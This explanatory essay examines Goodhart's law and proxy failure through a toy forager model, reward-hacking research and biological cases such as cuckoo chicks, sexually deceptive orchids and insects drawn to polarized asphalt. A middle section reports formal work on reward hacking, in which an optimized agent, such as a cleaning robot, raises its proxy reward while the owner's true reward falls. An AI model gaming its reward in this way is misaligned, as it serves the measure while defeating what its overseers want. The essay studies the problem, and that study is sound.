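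Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. The rule may be a simplification that was accurate enough in the familiar range, as a straight line can fit a short stretch of a curve. Or the world may work differently past some point, as in the table. Their example is wind speed, which depends on height differently near the ground than it does above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

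Garrabrant's example in *Goodhart Taxonomy* is the human taste for sugar. The post also shows that a limit on what is possible can have the same effect. Suppose that sweetness and energy tend to rise together, but that their squares can't add up to more than 100 in any food. A short search for the sweetest food turns up foods that are high in both. But a food with a sweetness of 10 must have zero energy, because 10 squared is already 100, and a long enough search will find a food close to that one.

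*Embedded Agency* compares this kind of failure to extrapolating beyond one's data and says it can happen with little or no warning. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests choosing an option that scores high, but not so high that it lies far outside familiar conditions. In the example, this means stopping at about 10, which requires knowing roughly where the familiar range ends.

### Distribution shift and tampering with the cue

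If sweetness stopped depending on energy at all, the forager whose foods had random errors would gain nothing by choosing sweeter foods. Foods would be as sweet and contain as much energy overall as before, but a food with a sweetness of 3 would have an expected energy of 0 instead of 1.5, the same as a food with a sweetness of 1. Every food would still be within the familiar range, but the forager would waste any time it spent comparing them. In much the same way, growing up together stopped indicating kinship on the kibbutz.

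Causal failure looks similar but starts with an action. If the forager eats a leaf that makes its next food taste 5 units sweeter, a food with a sweetness of 3 will taste like an 8, but its expected energy will still be 1.5. Manheim and Garrabrant describe three versions, in which a person acts on the proxy itself, on something that links the goal to the proxy, or on a cause that the two share. Their example of the third is a teacher who trains general test-taking skill in students whose scores on two tests are correlated. The training changes one of the reasons for the correlation, so one score becomes a worse guide to the other. The students may be no worse off, but further selection by the score will achieve less.

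*Goodhart Taxonomy* recognizes a failure as causal if it goes away when one looks for cases where the proxy is already high instead of raising the proxy. A forager that only chooses among foods as it finds them cannot fail in this way.

Causal failure is best treated as a mechanism that can operate in more than one of the forager's cases. The forager faces a distribution shift if cooks begin adding a calorie-free sweetener to everything without trying to influence anyone's choices, but faces an opponent if a producer adds it to make the forager choose one product over another.

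### Adversarial exploitation

Suppose a producer has 12 units of resources to use on each item it makes. A unit of sweetness takes 1 of these, and a unit of nutrient takes 4. The forager needs the nutrient but takes whichever item is sweetest. The producer tries small changes to the recipe and keeps those that get its items chosen.

| Stage of the producer's search | Sweetness | Nutrient | Spending |
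|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 2 | 4 + 8 = 12 |
| Middle | 8 | 1 | 8 + 4 = 12 |
| End | 12 | 0 | 12 + 0 = 12 |

For each unit of nutrient the producer leaves out, it can add four more units of sweetness. If several producers are at different stages of this substitution, the forager will pick the item with the least nutrient. This leaves the forager worse off than a distribution shift, which only made choosing by sweetness useless. The producer can bring this about just by learning which items the forager takes, without intending it or knowing anything about nutrition.

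Manheim and Garrabrant call this sort of case a cobra effect. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it. In their other adversarial cases, nobody offers a reward, but the second party knows how the first will choose. Suppose a trader can measure energy directly and has a pile of fruit that all scores 3 for sweetness. The fruit's energy varies around 1.5. The trader keeps the half with the most energy and sells the rest, so a forager that buys from the trader gets an average energy of about 0.94. The trader takes advantage of errors that were already there, without altering any fruit.

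An opponent can also exploit a proxy by manipulating only the few cases with the highest scores. *Goodhart Taxonomy* points out that this is easier than manipulating all of them. For example, a food producer that controls the sweetest item can ignore most of the food supply.

### Telling the cases apart

The causes of a failure are often hidden, but its behavior can narrow them down.

| Case | Does it need a second party? | Does it grow with search? | Does it end when old conditions return? |
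|---|---|---|---|
| Selection error | No | The shortfall grows, but energy still rises if large errors are rare | No, because it was there before |
| Exaggeration | No | Yes, once the search passes the familiar range | Yes, once the extreme foods are gone |
| Distribution shift | No | No | Yes |
| Adversarial exploitation | Yes | Yes, mainly with the producer's search | Only if the producer also stops |

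Exaggeration and distribution shift are easy to confuse because a change in surroundings can cause both. To tell them apart, one can remove the sweetest foods. Choosing by sweetness then works again among the milder foods if the problem was exaggeration, but remains useless if it was distribution shift.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be very useful and that regressional failure does not seem to be what the original law was about. The forager example supports both objections. The trader and the producer both count as adversaries, though one sorts food and the other redesigns it. Under regressional failure, the sweetest food is still the best choice, so the link between sweetness and food value has not really collapsed. Mateusz proposes a different classification in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*.

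Real cases also mix the categories. Hard candy has more concentrated sugar than fruit, which is exaggeration. It lacks the vitamins that used to come with sweetness, which is a distribution shift. If its maker adjusted the recipe according to what sold, that is exploitation. The tests can then give mixed results. Removing the maker's incentive would stop the recipe from changing, but cheap sugar would still be there.

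Restoring old conditions may also not undo the damage. In 1902, French officials in Hanoi, afraid of plague, paid for dead rats. When the corpses became a nuisance, they paid one cent for each tail instead. Soon people noticed rats without tails in the city, and some residents bred rats for the reward. When the officials ended the program, the breeders released their now worthless rats and the rat population surged. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) open *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* with this episode and argue that it has the same structure as addiction, school testing and courtship.

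### A general theory of proxy failure

John and colleagues describe every such case with four terms. The regulator is the part of a system that pursues the goal, which is the state it seeks to bring about. It does this by rewarding or selecting the agents, and the proxy is the property of the agents that the reward or selection depends on.

| Case | Regulator | Goal | Agents | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
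| Hanoi | Colonial government | Fewer rats | Residents | Rat tails |
| Courtship | Peahens | Fit offspring | Peacocks | Plumage |
| Addiction | The brain's system for ranking actions | The person's fitness or well-being | Neural representations of actions | Dopamine signals |
| The forager | The forager | Nutrient | Producers | Sweetness |

Neither the regulator nor the agents have to be conscious or intend to cheat. In the account of addiction, a drug raises the dopamine signal directly, which strengthens the brain's representations of taking the drug, whether or not the drug helps the person.

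Pressure toward failure arises under two conditions. First, the regulator's feedback must affect the agents, so that those with more of the proxy do better. Second, the system must be complex enough to offer ways of raising the proxy that are partly independent of the goal. Agents will then tend to find those ways, by planning or by blind variation, and they often take fewer resources than raising the proxy by serving the goal. The producer's recipe meets both conditions, since the forager's choices reward sweetness and sweetness costs a quarter as much as nutrient. John and colleagues also suggest that the same actions are less likely to maximize both proxy and goal in more complex systems, though they say this still needs rigorous testing.

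Their examples from biology include newborn opossums. A mother may bear more young than she has teats. In 1920, an observer saw 18 newborns reach the pouch and compete for 13 teats. The race works as a test of quality, with speed as the proxy. John and colleagues interpret the newborns' exceptionally strong forearms as an overinvestment in winning the race, because an otherwise weak infant with strong forearms can beat a healthier rival that developed evenly.

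Pressure does not always produce failure, and several things hold it back:

- **Selection on the regulator.** Peahens that fall for worthless signals should leave fewer descendants, and a firm that rewards its staff for the wrong things may go bankrupt.
- **A physical link.** Some signals are hard to fake because the quality they indicate also produces them.
- **Rising standards.** When agents produce more of the proxy, the regulator may demand more. Grades or ornaments then inflate but can remain informative.
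- **Weaker rewards.** Economic models find that an employer should pay less for measured performance when workers can distort the measure, which helps explain why many jobs pay a fixed wage.

The first of these gives an animal no immediate protection against a new food or a dummy egg.

Whether a proxy has failed also depends on the goal it is judged against. Nonacs, in a commentary on the article, argued that attractiveness is part of what a peahen should want in a mate, because attractive sons find mates. John and colleagues replied that there is no single correct goal and that failure is always relative to a particular one. They say that someone who uses an artificial sweetener to avoid calories is deliberately exploiting the failure of an evolved proxy.

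Another commentator, Burns, compared proxies with heuristics, the rules of thumb people use to make decisions. Burns argued that heuristics also rely on proxies, but that feedback does not make heuristics fail, perhaps because the regulator and the agents have compatible goals in successful heuristics. John and colleagues found the idea interesting but doubted that their theory should extend that far. They define a proxy as a single quantity that can go up or down, which lets researchers connect it to the mathematics of optimization, and they feared that a wider definition would lose too much precision.

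Burns's point still identifies a real distinction. A traveler who judges water by its clarity may fall ill, but streams do not become clearer because travelers drink from them. The rule can fail without any such feedback, through selection error or in a region where clear water carries parasites. Ripe fruit is an intermediate case. A plant gains when an animal eats its fruit and spreads the seeds, so both have an interest in the sugar being real, though their interests differ over how much sugar the fruit should contain.

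The reply to the commentaries draws a similar distinction between closed and open proxy failure. In a closed failure, pursuing the proxy makes it a worse guide, as with the rat tails. In an open failure, the proxy is poor for an outside reason, such as a distribution shift. Relying more on the proxy may help in an open failure if the proxy still carries some information, but it tends to make a closed failure worse.

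### When optimizing a proxy begins to hurt

Computer scientists have asked when a proxy is safe to optimize at all. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A policy, written π, is a complete rule for how to act. J<sub>1</sub>(π) is the total proxy reward that the policy earns on average, and J<sub>2</sub>(π) is the total true reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two available policies, π and π′, such that

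$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy and its goal are hackable if some change of policy improves the proxy but makes the true result worse, and unhackable otherwise.

The forager's exaggerated foods and the producer's recipes both meet the definition. For the forager, moving from a sweetness of 10 to 18 raises the proxy and lowers energy. Under selection error with bell-curve errors, expected energy is always half the sweetness, so sweetness is unhackable if the forager chooses only a level of sweetness. After the distribution shift, expected energy is the same at every level of sweetness. Sweetness is then unhackable because no choice can lower expected energy, but it is also useless as a guide to energy.

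Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the robot earns a reward only for the attic, the pair of proxy and true reward is hackable, because the robot will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning both of the other rooms. If it earns 1 for the attic and 1 for the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because no set of rooms that scores higher than another on the proxy is worth less to the owner.

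That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans only the attic has a proxy reward of 1 and a true value of 1. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten has a proxy reward of 0.9 but a true value of 1.9. The first policy scores higher on the proxy, although the owner should prefer the second. Skalse and colleagues proved that once the robot can use every possible random policy, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. With a finite list of policies, other unhackable pairs always exist.

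Under this strict definition, a single bad pair of policies is enough, even if the search for higher reward never finds it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai et al., 2023) measured how often the harm occurs in practice by training agents on imperfect proxies in many small simulated worlds, with gradually stronger optimization. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell.

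Their explanation is geometric. Suppose a forager has six hours to spend. An hour of gathering berries yields 2 units of sweetness and 1 of energy, while an hour of digging roots yields 1 of sweetness and 2 of energy. Starting from zero hours of each, the forager adds work in the proportion that raises sweetness fastest, which is two hours of berries for each hour of roots.

| Stage | Hours on berries | Hours on roots | Sweetness | Energy |
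|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The day is full | 4 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Maximum sweetness | 6 | 0 | 12 | 6 |

While the forager has free hours, sweetness and energy rise together. Once its day is full, it can gain sweetness only by moving hours from roots to berries, and each hour moved adds one unit of sweetness but reduces energy by one unit. The producer in the earlier example was in this position from the start because it was already spending its whole budget.

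More generally, each kind of reward corresponds to a direction in the space of possible policies. If the angle between the proxy's direction and the true one is less than 90 degrees, following the proxy helps at first. The path has to turn when it reaches a boundary of the space, and it may then lead away from the true goal. The angle in the example is about 37 degrees. A smaller angle makes a fall in the true reward less likely, while stronger optimization makes it more likely because the path meets more boundaries.

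Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for stopping before the true reward falls. The agent stops when the proxy's gain per unit of change in policy drops below a threshold, which depends on how large the angle might be. For the forager, with changes in policy measured in hours, the gain is 2.24 while the day is filling up and 0.71 afterward. The threshold for an angle of 37 degrees is 1.34, so the forager stops when the day is full and keeps its 8 units of energy. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in the true reward, but agents often stopped while it was still rising. The average loss was between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule also requires an upper limit on the angle, which a forager that cannot perceive energy cannot find directly.

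## Cuckoos, orchids and courtship signals that exploit preferences

A food producer can keep replacing nutrients with sweetness as long as foragers' rule for choosing food stays the same. In nature, the exploiter is often another species, or the other sex of the same species, and its victims evolve too. Animals that respond less to a false cue may leave more offspring, so later exploiters may face victims that are harder to fool.

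### How a cuckoo chick gets a brood's worth of food

The common cuckoo lays a single egg in the nest of a smaller bird, such as a reed warbler. Soon after hatching, the cuckoo chick pushes the other eggs or chicks out of the nest. Its foster parents feed it as often as they would feed four warbler chicks, and for longer. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs suggested in 1979 that the chick is a supernormal stimulus, whose body, bright open mouth (or gape) and begging display its hosts cannot resist.

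A cuckoo chick's rapid calls help explain why reed warblers feed it so often, since its size alone does not. In experiments published in 1998, Nick Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble replaced reed warbler broods with a single blackbird or song thrush chick, about as big as a cuckoo. The parents fed it about as often as they would feed one warbler chick. A blackbird or thrush chick calls about once a second, compared with about 3.6 times a second for a whole brood of warblers and 5.6 for a cuckoo. When a loudspeaker next to the substitute chick played the calls of a cuckoo or a warbler brood, the parents fed the chick as often as they would a cuckoo.

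In 1999 the same three researchers reported that reed warbler parents respond to a combination of two cues, the total area of open mouth they see and the rate of calling they hear. A cuckoo's mouth is large, but it shows less area than four warbler mouths, and the fast calling makes up the difference. As a toy example, suppose parents add the gape area, measured in warbler mouths, to the number of calls per second. A brood of four making 3.6 calls per second scores 4 + 3.6 = 7.6. A cuckoo with the gape area of two warblers, making 5.6 calls per second, scores 2 + 5.6 = 7.6. The cuckoo's calls are exaggerated, but its whole display is no stronger than an ordinary brood's. Kilner told Sridhar (2017), in *Revisiting Kilner et al. 1999*, that the team had wondered whether cuckoos had a special trick, but "they just tap into the existing rules."

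The color of the gape seems to matter little. Noble, Davies and colleagues (1999), in *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo (Cuculus canorus)*, reddened the mouths of host chicks. Robins, dunnocks and reed warblers gave these chicks no more food than their nestmates got, and reddening a whole brood of reed warblers did not make the parents feed it more often. Tanaka, Morimoto and colleagues (2011), in *Rethinking visual supernormal stimuli in cuckoos*, object that such experiments did not account for bird vision. Birds see ultraviolet light, so a mouth that looks cuckoo-red to a person may not look that way to a warbler. This objection weakens the evidence against an effect of red gapes, but it does not show that they have one.

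Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo, an Asian species, solves the same problem with a visual signal. Its chick has bare patches of skin on its wings that look like the gapes of extra chicks. Cowbird chicks often leave the host's young alive, and Kilner and her colleagues found that the extra beggars help a cowbird attract more food. A common cuckoo, however, is so much larger than its hosts that it would probably starve if it shared food with their chicks.

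Warbler chicks could also call faster, but they would gain less by it. If a chick used the energy of one meal on extra calling and this brought two more meals to the nest, a cuckoo alone in the nest would get both. A warbler chick in a brood of four would get half a meal on average, which is less than it used. The parents' rule therefore works well enough with their own young, because competition among the chicks keeps their calls tied to hunger.

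Cuckoo calls do not work on every bird. In *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) played recordings at barn swallow nests in northeastern China, where cuckoos rarely use swallows as hosts. They expected cuckoo calls to increase feeding, but both parents fed their chicks less often during the calls of cuckoo chicks raised by reed warblers than during silence or swallow calls. The cuckoo recordings were 3 to 6 decibels quieter than the swallow recordings, and the silent hour always came first, which could account for some of the drop. Even so, the results do not support the idea that the call is irresistible to all birds. Rivers (2014) likewise found that Bell's vireos, small American songbirds, fed a single foreign chick less than a typical brood of four of their own.

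### How far a parasite can exaggerate

A cuckoo chick that begged harder might get more food, but it might also reveal itself as a parasite. In *Parasites and supernormal manipulation* (2001), Øistein Holen and colleagues modeled this trade-off with hosts that either accept every chick or reject those that beg unusually hard. Hosts accept all chicks only if the parasite's begging stays below a threshold, which falls as parasitism becomes more common. If the parasite's optimal begging intensity is above that threshold, hosts that reject strong beggars spread through the population.

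A simplified version shows why the threshold moves. Let p be the share of nests with a cuckoo, h the chance that a rejecting host detects the cuckoo, and c what the host saves by abandoning it. Let a be the chance that the host mistakes its own brood for a cuckoo, and b the value of that brood. Rejection pays when

$$p\,h\,c > (1-p)\,a\,b$$

Suppose a brood is worth 4 young, abandoning a cuckoo early saves time worth 1 young, and a host that rejects cuckoos abandons its own brood by mistake 2% of the time.

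| Nests with a cuckoo | Share of cuckoos a rejecting host must detect to break even |
|---|---|
| 5% | More than 100%, so rejection never pays |
| 10% | 72% |
| 20% | 32% |
| 40% | 12% |

If 5% of nests held a cuckoo, begging would not favor hosts that reject cuckoos, however conspicuous it was. At 40%, rejection would be favored if begging exposed more than about one cuckoo in eight. Tian and colleagues report cuckoos in 62 of 373 local reed warbler nests (16.6%). At that rate, with the same hypothetical losses, hosts would have to detect about 40% of cuckoos for rejection to be favored.

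The model fits the fact that reed warblers feed a cuckoo chick as much as a brood of their own, but no more. So do other explanations, such as a limit on how much food a chick can use. The best-known defense against the chick also relies on a different cue. Some reed warblers desert a cuckoo before it leaves the nest, and Grim (2006), in *Experimental evidence for chick discrimination without recognition in a brood parasite host*, traced this to how long the parents had been feeding. They also deserted chicks of their own species when experiments prolonged the care, and how hard they had to work made no difference. A host that follows this rule does not need to recognize a cuckoo, and a cuckoo can't easily evade it because such a large chick takes longer to grow.

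Hosts that throw out foreign eggs still accept a foreign chick many times their weight. Arnon Lotem proposed an explanation in 1993. A bird that learns what its eggs look like from its first clutch usually sees its own eggs, even if the clutch includes a cuckoo egg. But if it learned what its chicks look like from a first nest that held only a cuckoo, it would reject its own young for the rest of its life. The harm from that error could outweigh the benefit of catching later cuckoos.

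Lotem treats acceptance as an equilibrium, in which resistance would harm hosts more than it helped them. Alternatively, acceptance may reflect an evolutionary lag, with a useful defense yet to evolve. Davies (1999), in *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*, sets out both possibilities and notes that rejection has drawbacks for hosts. Some Australian hosts do reject cuckoo chicks, which Kilner described as "a complete shock at the time", so such defenses can evolve. Researchers still know much less about this stage than about eggs, according to *Host‐Specific Vocal Similarity in Fledgling Levaillant's Cuckoos and Babblers in West Africa* (2026).

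### Orchids that imitate female insects

Some orchids offer no nectar and attract male wasps or bees with flowers that smell like a female, and often look and feel like one. A male tries to mate with the flower, picks up pollen and carries it to the next orchid he tries to mate with.

Male wasps deceived by orchids can lose sperm and chances to mate, as well as time. Anne Gaskett and colleagues reported in 2008 that male wasps of the species *Lissopimpla excelsa* often ejaculate on the Australian tongue orchids they pollinate, wasting sperm. In 2002, Bob Wong and Florian Schiestl had studied a wasp whose wingless females wait on plants for males to find them. They found that males learned to avoid places where orchids had fooled them. This saved the males further effort, but females waiting among the orchids attracted fewer males, so both sexes lost chances to mate.

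An orchid can attract pollinators without copying its model exactly. Nicolas Vereecken and Schiestl found in 2008 that males of a solitary bee responded more strongly to an orchid's scent than to that of local females, although the two blends differed slightly. The flower is a supernormal stimulus for these males because its scent is unfamiliar rather than an exaggerated version of the female's. Orchids can evolve to exploit such a preference because flowers with more attractive blends export more pollen.

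Resisting the orchids' deception can also harm a male. If females are scarce and other males are searching for them, a male that hesitates over every female-like scent may lose a mating, which matters far more than a few minutes on a flower. Gaskett and colleagues also pointed out that wasp mothers produce sons from unfertilized eggs. A female that finds no mate can therefore still have sons, which may become the orchids' next pollinators. Orchids may thus continue to exploit wasps even where this harms the wasps.

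### Courtship signals that borrow a response

Males can exploit a preference that females already have. A male túngara frog, from Central and South America, calls with a whine and sometimes adds one or more short "chucks". Females prefer calls with chucks. Michael Ryan and Stanley Rand reported in 1993 that females of a related species, whose own males make no chucks, also preferred calls to which the researchers had added them. This suggests that the preference already existed as a hidden "receiver bias", and that túngara males later evolved a sound that suited it. In 2008, Santiago Ron tested more of the frog's relatives and found that the preference was not general among them, which made the evidence less clear. Chucks also attract frog-eating bats, so they increase a male's risk of being eaten.

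Biologists call a courtship signal a sensory trap when it imitates something females respond to for another reason. Fissette, Buchinger and colleagues (2024) give several examples in *Sensory trap leads to reliable communication without a shift in nonsexual responses*. Male lyrebirds imitate alarm calls, which keeps females from leaving. Males of one small freshwater fish have ornaments that look like ants, which females try to eat.

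Such a trap can harm females at first and later become useful to them. In some splitfins, a group of Mexican fishes, males have a yellow band on the tail that resembles a damselfly larva, a common food. Females that chased tails caught less real prey, and females evolved to require a stronger stimulus. Males evolved brighter bands in response. Eventually females stopped treating the band as food but went on using it to choose mates. The band takes resources to produce, so it can indicate a male's condition.

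Adult sea lampreys live in open water and swim up streams to breed, guided by the smell of larvae living there. One chemical in that smell, 3kPZS, attracts them. Mature males release the same chemical from their gills, and females ready to spawn follow it to a nest. Larvae live near the nests, so a spawning female could easily follow the wrong source. Earlier work showed that she avoids this by ignoring 3kPZS when it comes with at least as much of a second chemical, PZS. Larvae release more PZS than 3kPZS, while males release much less.

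Fissette and colleagues asked whether migrating females, which can't yet breed, make the same distinction. They released tagged females at night in a Michigan river, below an island that divides the water into two channels, and added odors to one or both channels. Of 888 females, 293 entered a channel. The females were attracted to 3kPZS mixed with PZS in either the larval or the male proportion, and showed no significant preference between the two mixtures. Only 31 females chose between the mixtures, however, so the test could have missed a modest preference. When 51 others chose between the complete natural odors of larvae and males, they preferred the larval odor, probably because it contains other attractive chemicals.

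A migrating female loses little by following a male's scent, because it also leads her to a stream suitable for breeding. A spawning female has at most about a week to find a mate before she dies, so she benefits from a scent that leads her to one. Fissette and colleagues conclude that the trap became reliable communication without changing how females respond during migration. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from the direction the fish swam and earlier work with spawning females, and doesn't include a count of their offspring.

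### Is runaway sexual selection a proxy failure?

The biologist Ronald Fisher described how preferences and ornaments can reinforce each other. If peahens prefer long tails, the chicks of a choosy mother tend to inherit both her preference and their father's tail. Each generation can then have longer tails and stronger preferences, even after the tails begin to reduce survival. John and colleagues present this runaway process as a possible proxy failure, because the tail no longer indicates a healthy male.

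Nonacs objected that attractive sons find mates. Suppose, for example, that a peahen's long-tailed son survives to breed half the time and then gets three matings, while a short-tailed son survives 80% of the time but then gets only half a mating. On average, the long-tailed son gets 1.5 matings and the short-tailed son gets 0.4. A peahen who chose the healthier, short-tailed father would have fewer grandchildren, so the tail still predicts what matters to her fitness. Nonacs made a similar point about the strong forearms of newborn opossums. A newborn gains nothing by reaching a teat if developing those forearms kills it before it breeds, so selection should balance reaching the teat against surviving to breed.

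In reply, John and colleagues imagine a second population on another island, where a predator catches peacocks with above-average tails, so runaway selection never starts. The males there waste less on display, and the population's average fitness is higher. In the example above, if every peahen chooses long tails, every son has a long tail and none has an advantage, but half of the sons die early instead of a fifth. John and colleagues cite the club-winged manakin, a South American bird whose modified wings may have helped individual males win mates while making the species less able to survive.

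Nonacs is right if the measure is individual fitness, because a peahen surrounded by others who prefer long tails makes no mistake by sharing their taste. The island comparison shows harm to the population, but natural selection does not generally shape a peahen's preferences for the population's benefit. Runaway selection is therefore a poor example of an evolved cue that has stopped serving fitness. In a better example from the same article, a male fish makes an easily produced substitute for the red pigments that females use to judge his condition.

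### Why exploitation can persist

When both sides keep evolving, rising standards can become an arms race, which John and colleagues call a proxy treadmill, a term from McCoy and Haig (2020). Human pregnancy may be an example. Mothers apparently once used luteinizing hormone to judge whether an early embryo was viable. Embryos evolved a hormone that imitates it, and mothers came to require more. Embryos now produce enormous amounts of the imitation, and mutations have made it last longer in the blood. The signal now takes far more resources to produce, but a weak embryo may still fail to make enough of the hormone.

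How much cheating the victims tolerate depends on how much their mistakes harm them. Many harmless insects have the bright colors of poisonous ones. Predators continue to avoid those colors because they lose little by passing up a harmless meal, while eating a poisonous one may kill them. The imitators can do well while they are rare, but if most brightly colored insects were harmless, a predator that tried them would eat better than one that avoided them. Holen's threshold works the same way, with cuckoos in place of the harmless insects.

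Coevolution therefore often limits exploitation without ending it. Victims evolve resistance only if they inherit differences in how they respond, being fooled reduces their reproductive success more than resisting does, and enough generations pass for resistance to spread. Reed warblers have lived with cuckoos for many generations, and most still feed the cuckoo chick.

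## Wild animals caught by human-made cues

Mayflies sometimes mistake asphalt roads for water and lay their eggs there, where none hatch. A cuckoo benefits when a warbler feeds its chick, but nobody benefits from eggs on a road, so roads do not evolve into better imitations of water. But roads are recent, so mayflies have had little time to evolve a defense. In 2002 Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman named such cases evolutionary traps. The animal follows a cue that served its ancestors well but now leads to a worse option, because its surroundings have changed suddenly, usually through human activity. When the cue misleads an animal about where to live or breed, biologists call this an ecological trap, a term from the 1970s.

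Every trap involves a distribution shift, meaning that the animal applies its rule in conditions different from those in which the rule evolved. In some traps the cue is also stronger than anything in nature, while in others it is misleading but of ordinary strength.

### Three routes into a trap

Robertson and Hutto (2006), in *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence*, explain that a change can make a poor option more attractive, make an attractive option worse, or do both. For example, birds might choose a wood by how dense and green it looks. The table scores woods out of 10 for appearance and for quality, meaning how well birds breed there. It compares an unaltered good wood, which scores 7 on both, with woods that people have altered. The situations come from Robertson and Hutto, but the scores are invented.

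| What people did | Appearance | Quality | Where birds settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted shrubs in a poor wood until it looked normal | 7 | 3 | Either wood |
| Planted far more shrubs in the poor wood | 9 | 3 | The poor wood |
| Sprayed a good wood, killing the insects that birds eat | 7 | 3 | Either wood |
| Used a spray that also made the leaves glisten | 9 | 3 | The sprayed wood |

The altered wood is an equal-preference trap if birds are as likely to settle there as in the better wood, and a severe trap if they prefer the altered wood. An equal-preference trap catches only the birds that happen to choose it, while a severe trap also draws birds away from good habitat.

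*Trojan Females and Judas Goats* (Robertson, Ostfeld and Keesing, 2017) describes an equal-preference trap in the Negev Desert. A restoration project planted trees where none had grown before, and shrikes used them as perches for hunting a critically endangered lizard. The lizards did not choose habitat by its trees, so they found the planted areas as attractive as before. Indigo buntings, a North American songbird, faced a severe trap when researchers cut clearings in a forest, some with much more edge than others. Older males preferred the clearings with more edge and returned to them year after year, but so many predators hunted along the edges that the birds there raised fewer young.

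Animals also make the opposite error by avoiding a good option, such as a restored habitat or a nutritious new food. *Trojan Females and Judas Goats* calls such an option an undervalued resource, while *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* counts the error as another kind of trap. The error can be hard to correct because an animal that avoids a good place never learns that the place is good.

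### What counts as proof

Robertson and Hutto argue that to prove a trap exists, researchers must show that animals prefer an option, or like it as much as the alternative, even though it gives them lower fitness. Researchers can estimate fitness from survival or breeding success. Preference is harder to measure, because many animals may live in a place even though they would prefer to be elsewhere.

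Boström-Einarsson, Bonin and colleagues (2025), in *Density dependent habitat selection in response to habitat loss*, surveyed a small damselfish on 379 coral colonies in Papua New Guinea during an outbreak of coral-eating starfish. Where more than three-quarters of the colonies were dead, the fish occupied as many dead colonies as live ones. Adults used dead coral only where the remaining live colonies were exceptionally crowded. This suggests that crowding had pushed them out, so the equal numbers are not enough to show that they could not tell live coral from dead. Young fish were more likely to use a dead colony if an adult already lived there, and the adult may have been a misleading cue to good habitat.

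Choice experiments give better evidence of preference, as do observations of which territories migrating birds take first, where dominant animals settle and whether residents come back. Robertson and Hutto examined 45 papers that researchers had presented or cited as evidence of ecological traps. Only eight had a reasonable measure of preference, and only five met all three requirements. Eighteen relied on the density of animals or nests. Another five used artificial nests, which can show where predators take eggs but not where a bird would choose to lay them.

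By 2017 the evidence had grown, and a wider search by Robertson, Ostfeld and Keesing found 594 papers, 44 of which measured both preference and fitness. The two counts do not show whether standards improved, because the larger total includes every paper the search found. Hale and Swearer's systematic review, *Ecological traps* (2016), found that most field studies had examined how traps affected behavior in a few habitat patches close together. Such studies can show that animals in those patches choose badly, but not that the wider population is declining as a result.

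### Water, asphalt and glass

Two of the five papers that met Robertson and Hutto's requirements concerned insects and polarized light. Sunlight vibrates in all directions at right angles to its path. When it reflects off a smooth, level surface such as a pond, the reflected light vibrates mostly from side to side, which physicists call horizontal polarization. Its degree, d, depends on the amounts of horizontally vibrating light, H, and vertically vibrating light, V:

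$$d = \frac{H - V}{H + V}$$

The surface of a pond might reflect 10 units of horizontally polarized light (H) and no vertically polarized light (V) toward an insect. If the bottom is black and reflects nothing, the degree of polarization (d) is 100%. If the bottom is pale sand and reflects another 10 units, half horizontal and half vertical, H is 15, V is 5 and d falls to 50%. Dark, smooth surfaces therefore polarize light most strongly.

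For most of evolutionary history, water was the main source of horizontally polarized light on land, and insects that breed in fresh water evolved eyes that detect it. Robertson, Keddy-Hector and colleagues (2018), in *Susceptibility to ecological traps is similar among closely related taxa*, put the polarization of light reflected from natural waters at about 30% to 80%. Light reflected from solar panels, dark glass buildings, cars and some asphalt is commonly at least 95% polarized.

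They tested how flies respond to this range at five streams in New York State. They put salad oil in trays painted in five shades from white to black, which polarized light by 16%, 28%, 51%, 87% and 99%. They set the trays in rows 5, 10 and 50 meters from the bank and moved them within each row every 20 minutes to avoid bias from position. The oil caught 6,720 flies with aquatic larvae. Seven families were common enough to analyze, and all seven landed in greater numbers on the more strongly polarizing trays, especially those that polarized light more than any natural water does.

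In two families, the biting midges and the long-legged flies, the catch fell slightly as polarization rose from 87% to 99%. The researchers report no such fall in the other five. Polarization cannot exceed 100%, so there is little room to test anything stronger. Black flies preferred strong polarization most clearly near the stream, but nonbiting midges did so 10 meters away. Moving a solar farm a little further from a river might therefore protect some insects and not others.

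The trays measured preference but not losses, because the oil killed every fly it caught. Robertson and Hutto review work from the 1990s that gives evidence of losses. György Kriska and colleagues found that mayflies can prefer asphalt to the surface of a pond or stream, and a female that lays her eggs on asphalt loses them all. Gábor Horváth and colleagues found that dragonflies preferred pools of crude and waste oil even when water was nearby, and died after landing on them. Robertson and Hutto classify both cases as severe traps in which the cue is exaggerated.

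Street lamps can worsen the problem by attracting night-flying insects, which steer by the moon. *Trojan Females and Judas Goats* reports that insects prefer to lay eggs on artificial polarizing surfaces that have a lamp above them, and that the lamp seems to matter more than the polarization. Moonlight guides flight and polarized light guides egg-laying, so there was little selection pressure to keep responses to the two cues separate.

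### A parasite on the road

A preference for stronger polarization may once have led insects to water that lasts all year. Sawada, Sato and colleagues (2024), in *A potential evolutionary trap for the extended phenotype of a nematomorph parasite*, measured 30 bodies of water in Japan. Permanent waters polarized light by 38% on average, compared with 13% for those that dry out, probably because permanent waters are deeper and darker. An insect could therefore find lasting water by choosing the strongest polarization, as long as nothing on land polarized light more strongly than water.

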